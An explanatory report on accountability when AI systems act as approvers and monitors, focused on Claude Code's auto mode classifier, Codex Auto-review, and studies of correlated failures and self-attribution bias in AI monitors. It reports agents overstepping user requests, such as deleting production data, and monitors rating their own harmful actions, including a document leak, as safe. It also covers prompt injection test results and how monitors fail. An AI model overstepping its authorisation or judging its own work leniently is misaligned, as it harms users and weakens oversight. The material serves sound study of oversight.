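# AI systems as approvers, monitors, incident responders and investigators: what happens to accountability

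## Accountability chains and the roles AI systems now fill in them

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain its conduct and the other can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. To prevent serious harm, organisations usually divide the work among more than two roles: one person acts, another approves the action beforehand, others watch for trouble, sort the alarms, repair the damage and find out what happened, and a named person or body answers for the result. An *accountability chain* is the ordered set of these roles, and a *layer* is any role in the chain that can stop or report a harmful action.

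AI systems now fill several of these roles. Most are language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, or agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, change files and send messages. Often the work they check comes from another AI system. Accountability chains were designed for humans, who can lose their jobs and who tend to overlook different things from one another. It is not obvious how much of that design still works when AI systems take their place.

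### Answering for an action

The definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor owes the forum information and reasons, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined career. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction, whether or not the forum uses it, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. A company that publishes complete logs of its software's behaviour is therefore transparent, but it has not been held to account if no particular body can demand an explanation of them.

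Responsibility is a looser word than accountability. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of its senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was part of his role. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he blamed the winter storms. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and the courts held him responsible, meaning liable.

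Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply a version of this scheme to AI systems. An AI system can have a task, and it can cause a harm if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient to produce that harm. Many other parties may also be causes of the same event. They argue that an AI system cannot have a legal or moral duty, be liable or be morally accountable, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Philosophers can dispute the second reason, but the first is enough to settle who pays damages. A separate dispute is whether this leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no one seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

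Accountability can also be separate from cause and liability when only humans are involved. A minister may have to explain to parliament a blunder she neither made nor knew about. A manufacturer may owe compensation, as Johnson notes, for a defect it did everything possible to prevent.

### A deleted customer database

Suppose an online shop with two million customers wants to delete the accounts that nobody has used for five years. An engineer, the *doer*, writes a short program to do this but reverses one condition, so it deletes the active accounts and keeps the unused ones. A colleague, the *approver*, has to agree before the program can run, but reads the change late on a Friday and doesn't notice the mistake. Once the program starts, a *monitor*, meaning whoever watches actions and raises alerts, sees the number of records falling and sends a warning, which arrives among forty others.

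*Triage* is sorting alerts or cases to decide which ones a person sees, and how soon. The triager on duty deals first with a fault in the payment system. An hour later, the triager passes the database alert up to someone with the authority to halt the program, which is called *escalation*. The *incident responder* stops the program, withdraws its access and restores the data held in the backups. Over the following week, an *investigator* reconstructs the sequence of events from logs and interviews. The *owner*, the person or organisation that must explain the result and bear its consequences, writes to the customers and appears before the data-protection regulator.

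Strictly speaking, the approver and the monitor exercise control, which Bovens treats as broader than accountability. Accountability concerns past conduct, and here it begins when the regulator starts asking questions. But it also affects conduct beforehand, because people who expect to be questioned adjust what they do. An approver who knows that an investigator may later read the approval has a reason to check more carefully.

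The regulator faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: several people contributed to the loss, and an outsider can hardly tell how much each of them did. A forum can respond by holding the organisation to account as a single body, by holding the person at the top to account for everyone, by picking any member to answer for all, or by judging each individual on their own contribution. Naming an owner usually means holding the person at the top to account for everyone. The regulator then doesn't have to work out who did what, but risks punishing the owner out of proportion to what she did. The arrangement is tolerable because the owner can put the same questions to the people below her. Bovens points out that middle managers in a hierarchy are both forum and actor, since they hear an account from those below them and owe one to those above.

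### AI systems in the middle of the chain

An AI agent can take the engineer's place, with AI systems in every role between the agent and the owner, who is still a person. A second model receives each command the agent proposes and returns a verdict. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules search the command for known dangerous patterns, one or more language models act as judges, and sometimes a human reviewer follows. Another model reads the activity logs and raises alerts, another ranks the alerts, an agent cuts off access and repairs the database, and another drafts the report on what went wrong.

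Organisations have practical reasons for giving these roles to AI systems, starting with the volume of work. If a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to review each, approval takes 167 hours a day, or about twenty-one people working eight-hour shifts. Their salaries could easily cancel out whatever the agents save. Human review can also be too slow. Yang points out that an agent can delete a production database, the one that serves real customers, in a single call, so a review on Monday morning comes too late. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty specialists, adds that the number of interacting components may exceed what a human analyst can reason about, so oversight may itself need AI assistance. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI approvers let harmful actions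 through.

An AI system that replaces a person in the middle of the chain cannot serve as both forum and actor, as the person did. An AI approver can do part of a forum's work by rejecting a command or demanding a justification, but it cannot be an actor in Bovens's sense. If the owner asks why it allowed the deletion, it will give a fluent answer, but it risks nothing by answering, and its explanation may not match the process that produced the verdict. The company can retrain or replace the model, but this repair is hardly a sanction. A real account has to come from the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what it should pass on, and they may not all work for the company. Jenkins and colleagues observe that one agent may combine a model, tools and data from several parties, and that another party may hold the logs an overseer needs.

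How much of the chain still works depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Do the layers fail together, or does each catch some of what the others miss?
2. Do the checkers side with the checked?
3. Can a person own a decision that an AI system has already filtered?

A checker that sides with the party it checks may go as far as *collusion*, in which the two act together against the interest of whoever appointed the checker. Security planners know this problem from human guards. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes the two-man rule for handling nuclear weapons, under which no insider is ever alone with one; Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people. The rule is based on the assumption that two traitors on the same shift are much less likely than one. When applied to AI systems, "collusion" refers to their conduct, whether or not anything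 in the software deserves to be called a motive.

Ownership can fail without any misconduct. Jenkins and colleagues list what an overseer needs: the causal power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The shop's owner has the authority, but may know only what the triage model passed on. Porter and colleagues say that anyone given a role must be able to perform it, and give the example of an autonomous car whose designers expect a human to take over instantly. Information alone would not solve the problem, because of *automation bias*, the tendency of people to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. An owner who reads a confidently worded summary from the investigating agent sees the facts as the agent arranged them, and is tempted to agree with it.

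### What a second layer is worth

The first of the three questions has a precise form. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. For two layers, A and B, the chance that a harmful action gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose layers A and B each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, B misses 10% of what A missed, so 1% of harmful actions get past both. If B instead misses half of what A missed, 5% get past both. B's overall miss rate is 10% in either case, so testing B alone can't distinguish the two cases. Two layers' failures are *correlated* when they miss the same actions more often than they would by chance.

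Lenders have the same problem with borrowers who default at the same time. Open Risk Manual's *Default Correlation* gives a formula for the correlation between two such events, and for two layers with an equal miss rate p it rearranges to:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent layers. The second is the increase due to overlap, where the correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers always miss the same cases. The 5% example corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44.

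| Correlation ρ | Both miss, when each misses 10% | Both miss, when each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

When the layers' misses are correlated, the joint miss rate is higher than the product of their individual miss rates, and the better the layers, the larger the relative increase. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of two mediocre layers and multiplies that of two excellent ones by eleven.

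The coefficient ρ can be misleading when the miss rates differ. If A misses 5% of cases and B misses 20%, including every case that A misses, then adding B catches no further cases, but ρ is only 0.46. Yang gives the general formula for the maximum ρ at given miss rates, and also converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. The two layers in the 5% example are equivalent to 1.3 independent layers.

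Safety engineers use a different measure, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable the whole redundant group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where the parts share their environment, design or maintenance. If one checker misses half of what another missed, the pair would have a beta factor above 40%.

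People who add a safety layer usually assume that the layers' failure rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the problem with this advice: "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. No laboratory could test a system long enough to confirm the smaller figure. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation regulation, multiplication is appealing partly because it lets engineers demonstrate on paper a reliability that they could never observe.

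Downer gives two examples of the assumption failing. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The multiplied figure had made this seem so improbable that the industry taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1996 a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket encountered a number too large for it to handle, shut down, and handed control to an identical backup, which did the same a few milliseconds later. Layers with different designs can also fail together. Some cases are harder than others, and Yang notes that difficulty alone can make independently built components fail on the same ones.

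Human layers can also become dependent when the people in them know about the other layers. *Diffusion of responsibility* means that each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down despite reviews by more than 100 people. Norman was endorsing Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warns that extra guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. Sagan blamed common causes of failure, shirking, and overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists.

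The size of these effects is much less certain. Bunn replied that Sagan's model has each additional guard subtract 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, so that a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by a twentieth, total protection climbs to nearly 100% and stays there as the force grows. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption is right. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot supply the missing measurements. The evidence suggests that shirking can cancel part of a new layer's value, but someone has to measure how much.

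Extra layers also add false alarms, even when they work as intended, because any one layer can raise the alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that a layer flags. Two monitors that each flag 5% of harmless actions will together flag nearly 10% if they err independently, which means almost a thousand alerts for 10,000 harmless actions a day. All of these go to triage, and if the triager drops a true alert among them, it doesn't matter how many monitors raised it. An AI approver that returns "review" instead of "block" also depends on a later step. Yang points out that this counts as a catch only if there is a human reviewer downstream to take the case. Downer describes a similar weakness in aircraft, where duplicated parts need a mechanism to manage them, and engineers cannot keep duplicating that mechanism forever.

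## AI reviewers that replace human approval of coding agents' actions

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf. Both used to rely on the developer to approve their riskier steps, unless she had switched the checks off. In 2026 each company released an AI system to decide whether to approve these steps, Anthropic with *auto mode* in March and OpenAI with *Auto-review* in April.

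At first, developers had to choose auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user had already set something else. By late November, Anthropic had made it the starting mode on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code, except in organisations that apply the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Their sessions still start with a human approver.

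### Approval fatigue

When a person is the approver, the agent pauses to show the command it is about to run, and the person answers yes or no. The person may have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. *Approval fatigue* is the resulting loss of attention, when people keep clicking "approve" but stop reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

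An approval rate this high does not prove that anyone is careless, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect approver would accept nearly all of them. OpenAI's AI reviewer accepts about 99% of the actions it reviews. The steps people take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of those who use the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among OpenAI staff. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards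 off.

Claude Code can write a plan and wait for the user's agreement before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may have wanted something else. But a plan arrives once per task, in ordinary language, and concerns what the developer is trying to build, while commands arrive every few minutes and are usually routine. People seem to pay attention to approval requests that are rare and readable, so some of the approval fatigue probably comes from how the products present these requests.

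### A command under auto mode

Suppose the online shop's engineer asks Claude Code to delete the unused accounts. The agent first writes a script. Nobody approves this step, because auto mode lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without approval. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits afterwards in the project's version history.

The agent then proposes to run the script on the shop's database. Claude Code first checks the command against any rules that the engineer or her employer has written. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it run, although auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code. If no rule applies, the command goes to the *classifier*, a separate language model that either lets an action run or blocks it.

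In Anthropic's published design, the classifier receives the engineer's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's commands, including the text of the script. It doesn't receive the agent's commentary or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the commentary so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It left out the other material because of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. However, leaving them out can also deprive the classifier of useful information. If the agent queried the database to find out how many accounts the script would delete, the classifier would see the query but not the result.

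The classifier mostly checks whether the engineer authorised the action. By default it blocks many kinds of action, including production changes and mass deletion of cloud storage, and it treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history. According to Anthropic, the engineer can lift most blocks by describing the exact action in a message, but a few, including the one on sending data outside the organisation, stay in place whatever she writes. Checking authorisation would not catch the reversed condition, because she did ask for a deletion. The classifier would have to detect from the code that the script selects the wrong accounts.

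The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, leans towards blocking and produces no explanation. A second stage runs only if the first flags the action. It reasons about the case in writing and can clear the action. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together flagged 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, because the classifier blocks an action only if both stages object.

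After a block, the agent receives the reason, usually just the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the human prompts return. Anthropic lists a few other cases in which a person gets a prompt, including the first attempt to read a file outside the project and, in the terminal, a command that would delete a critical directory such as the user's home folder. If nobody answers the deletion prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. An unattended run may have nobody to ask, in which case the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

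### A command under Auto-review

Codex starts in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the agent can typically read files, edit its own workspace and run local commands, but cannot reach the network. Actions the sandbox permits run without review. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the agent must request approval from a second Codex agent, the reviewer, before it contacts a new website or edits a file outside its workspace.

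Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the coding agent because the coding agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to rule on the request. However, using a model from the same family may not provide real separation.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It reads a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its commands and their outputs, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is excluded. The reviewer can therefore check claims against the evidence, but it also reads the agent's account of events. Anthropic found that a fuller transcript made its classifier worse, but this may not hold for a different reviewer.

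A refusal comes with a rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, Codex ends the turn. The user can choose an action from a list of recent refusals and approve it for a single retry. The reviewer also examines the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. An employer's policy takes precedence over the user's own, so an AI reviewer applying it can overrule the user.

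### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. The remaining 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3. The proportions vary with the kind of work and the settings.

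The reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, and its test results can be used to estimate how many of the approved actions were harmful. On synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, it denied 90.3% and so missed about one in ten. If the same rate held in real use and all seven denials were correct, the 720 requests included about 7.75 harmful ones (7 divided by 0.903), and the reviewer approved about 0.75 of them. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and 720 of those go to the reviewer, that is about five harmful approvals a week.

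Both assumptions are uncertain. Some of the seven denials may have been false alarms, and a catch rate measured on invented cases may not hold for real ones. If the reviewer caught only half of the harmful actions, seven correct denials would mean it had also missed seven, and the user would still see the same three questions. The miss rate can't be calculated from the number of denials alone, because it also depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer approved.

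Codex keeps the reviewer's transcripts on the user's computer by default, so she could read the 713 approvals afterwards, but this would bring back most of the work that Auto-review saved her. OpenAI suggests that users have Codex analyse these records before changing their settings, which puts another AI between the user and the actions. The records leave out the 9,280 actions in the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage these actions can do, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside it unseen, or submit a request that looks harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

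### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare its classifier with human approvers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that this was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

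The human testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This fall is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot fully explain the testers' low catch rate, because they missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

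Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people rejected 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier missed commands independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 16. They caught 6 (5%). If the 1,053 cases were all separate, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw, and if there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could explain the gap.

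The most likely explanation for the overlap in misses is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models. The correlation between the misses is only 0.09, but with a human miss rate of 86%, the maximum possible was 0.14. The overlap makes little difference in absolute terms because the testers would have added few catches either way. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the number of catches from 937 to 943, or to about 953 if the misses had been independent.

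In auto mode, however, the person gets a prompt only after the classifier has repeatedly blocked something, apart from the few cases that rules single out, so she never sees the 116 commands that it allowed. She can release a blocked action but cannot stop one that the classifier allowed. In the experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 85%. A developer who knows that the classifier has just blocked actions three times would presumably look more carefully than the testers did, but the figure is still a reason to doubt that returning to human prompts adds much protection.

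### How much the evidence can support

The two vendors ran or commissioned nearly all of these studies, and both benefit when their agents work longer without stopping. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. But Anthropic also uses the product itself, and its staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone there works in auto mode.

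The experiment's weakest point is its testers. The project wasn't theirs, and no customers would lose their accounts if a tester clicked "approve". Unfamiliar code is also harder to judge. A speaker describing OpenAI's code review model in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* says that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a review comment was correct when they were not responsible for the system. Developers working on their own production database would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. We don't know how much more, and many developers switch the prompts off altogether, which suggests that they are no more vigilant than the testers.

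Data from real use agree with the experiment's results but have different weaknesses. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, checking for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm of this kind, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they do not measure the rate of harm across all use.

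Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all checks off, so the classifier had very few attacks left to stop. The result for Codex is more informative about reviewers. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review.

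Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks by about 70%. Trębacz and colleagues had reported that it caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after Trajectory Labs finished its test. But the lower figure is not surprising, because the attacks that matter to a reviewer have already fooled the agent, and a reviewer may miss more of these than of attacks in general.

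Few tests have been run without the companies' involvement. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarizes one, reports that auto mode had a high overall miss rate when the user's permission was ambiguous.

Anthropic itself reports that the classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, about nine of 52. The sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it compares the classifier with the average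 paid tester, and a careful engineer about to change a live database may do far better.

### Who owns an action that no person saw

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual customers on the Pro and Max plans, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the service does on her behalf, including changes to software. She agrees not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. Anthropic limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or six months of her fees, and she must cover the company's losses from claims that arise from her use of the service. All of this applies only as far as the law allows. The terms took effect in October 2025, five months before auto mode existed. Team and Enterprise customers have separate commercial terms.

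OpenAI's consumer terms seem to leave risk with the user without spelling out any duties an agent owes them. Loyal Agents compared the terms of four consumer AI products and found this pattern in all four. OpenAI's business agreement goes further and expressly rules out an agency relationship, a legal relationship in which one party acts for another and owes it duties such as loyalty.

Users' duty to confirm actions independently is hard to reconcile with a product meant to spare them that work. In August 2026, Anthropic's security documentation still made users responsible for reviewing proposed commands "before approval", and on the same page described a classifier that reviews actions "instead of you". The two statements are compatible if the first applies only to manual approval. In that case, no person has to review an action in auto mode before it runs, but the user is still responsible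 for it.

Claude Code explicitly transfers responsibility to the user in only one mode, which turns off permission checks entirely. Before first using this mode, the user must accept responsibility in a dialog for what the agent does without those checks, and the program closes if they decline. Auto mode has no such step. Users whose sessions start in auto mode by default see a notice with a link to the documentation.

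Codex is more useful to an owner who has to explain the result. Its reviewer returns a rationale with its decision, and the user can look it up in the stored transcripts. In the design Anthropic published in March, most approved actions pass at the first stage, which outputs only a yes or no. An engineer who later wants to know why the classifier allowed a deletion may find no recorded reasoning.

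A user can keep more control by setting rules in advance. An ask rule makes the agent get her approval for a particular kind of command even in auto mode, and a deny rule blocks it in every mode. These rules partly meet Porter and colleagues' condition that anyone given a role must be able to perform it. But she has to foresee which commands will matter, and the rules don't help someone who has never opened the settings.

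Company administrators can make auto mode the default for everyone or turn it off. Anthropic gives the example of Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 of its employees. An engineer there may not have chosen the AI reviewer or seen the action it approved. If her agent deletes the wrong accounts, her employer is better placed than she is to answer for it, because the employer decided which actions a person would see.

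## The same model, or a similar one, in two layers

The reviewer that approves or rejects a Codex agent's requests is another Codex agent. If it misses the same problems as the first agent, it adds less protection than a second layer should. This can happen because a model may be lenient towards work it has just produced. Two models may also share blind spots without favouring anyone, as two doctors from the same medical school may both miss a disease that their course left out. Leniency depends largely on how the checker receives the work, so an organisation can reduce it with little effort. Shared blind spots are harder to remove, and they occur even between models from rival companies.

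### A model that marks its own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied leniency by asking models to rate the same action in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had pasted in. In the *previous-turn* format, it appeared as the model's own earlier answer, and the user then asked for a rating. In the *same-turn* format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. *Self-attribution bias* is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the last two formats than in the baseline. A model's preference for its own style can't explain the difference, because the action is the same.

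The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four coding and tool-use datasets. In one, the models wrote patches for real software problems, and test suites determined which patches worked. In another, the researchers planted prompt injections in the code and kept only the patches in which a model had obeyed them, so every patch was insecure. The third contained 200 computer-use situations, many with phishing emails, and the fourth involved an email assistant that could leak confidential documents.

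For the working and failing patches, they report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore went from misordering one pair in a hundred to misordering eight or eleven. The bias raised the ratings of failing patches, which the monitor is meant to catch, more than those of working ones.

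In the prompt injection setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work. The most extreme reversals came from the email assistant. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the document itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

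The bias appeared when the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it wrote the patch did not cause the bias. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Stated authorship may still matter elsewhere, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels shift judges' verdicts in both directions.

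Because the problem depends on who actually wrote the action, it is easy to miss in testing. A team testing its monitor usually runs it on a fixed set of labeled actions. These come from people or other models, so the test doesn't measure how the monitor rates its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A team with this result might block every patch rated below 5, because that rule stopped nearly all the failing patches in the test. In use, the monitor would rate patches it had just written, and some failing ones would pass because it rated them 6 instead of 4.

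A developer can avoid most of this by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Asking in the old conversation takes less computation because the model has already processed the text, so the worse design is tempting. Auto mode and Auto-review both avoid that format by sending the action to a separate model or agent. An investigator that reads transcripts from the same kind of model, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the evaluation organisation METR, needs the same precaution.

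The experiments were short and fairly simple, and they did not cover the long sessions in which coding agents now work. The models are also more than a year old, and the bias did not appear for every model in every setting. The results still bear on whether AI checkers side with the models they check, because they show an effect like collusion in models that almost certainly weren't plotting anything. Khullar and colleagues conclude that such failures can happen without deliberate scheming, so finding one doesn't prove scheming. Deliberate protection of other models is a separate problem.

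### Leniency that survives a fresh conversation

Starting a new conversation removes the cue that the model has just produced the work, but the work still resembles what the model would have written. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for it with questions about medical images, using only answers known to be wrong. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

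In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. One proposed explanation is that judges favor text that is easy for them to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were about equally predictable to the judge and still found self-preference on a coding benchmark, but it almost disappeared on a health benchmark.

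Many measurements of self-preference are weaker than they look. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answer every time. The medical image study avoids this objection because all of its answers were wrong. The effect is also not universal. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of leading models judging their own families more leniently. Self-preference seems common enough that an organisation should test for it, but its size in one task is a poor guide to its size in another.

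### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

A checker with no self-preference at all can still share the doer's errors. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that allows for accuracy, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

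CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂)·m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. m represents the chance that two wrong answers coincide, and is the average of 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options in a question. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as much as independent models would, positive when they agree more, and at most 1.

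Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both wrong on 10 questions, and on 8 of those they choose the same wrong option. They are both right on 70, so they agree on 78 and c_obs is 0.78. Equally accurate but independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.653, of the questions. CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.37. If the models had chosen different wrong options on all 10 questions, CAPA would be only 0.13. An ordinary correlation of errors would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on whether each model was wrong.

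The difference matters when one model grades the other. If the second model grades the first model's answers by comparing them with its own, it passes 8 of the 20 wrong answers, because it gave the same ones. An independent model of the same accuracy would pass between one and two on average. The simpler correlation is enough for an approver that only allows or blocks an action, since it can miss a harmful action only by allowing it.

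Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, because the judges tended to resemble the more accurate models. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

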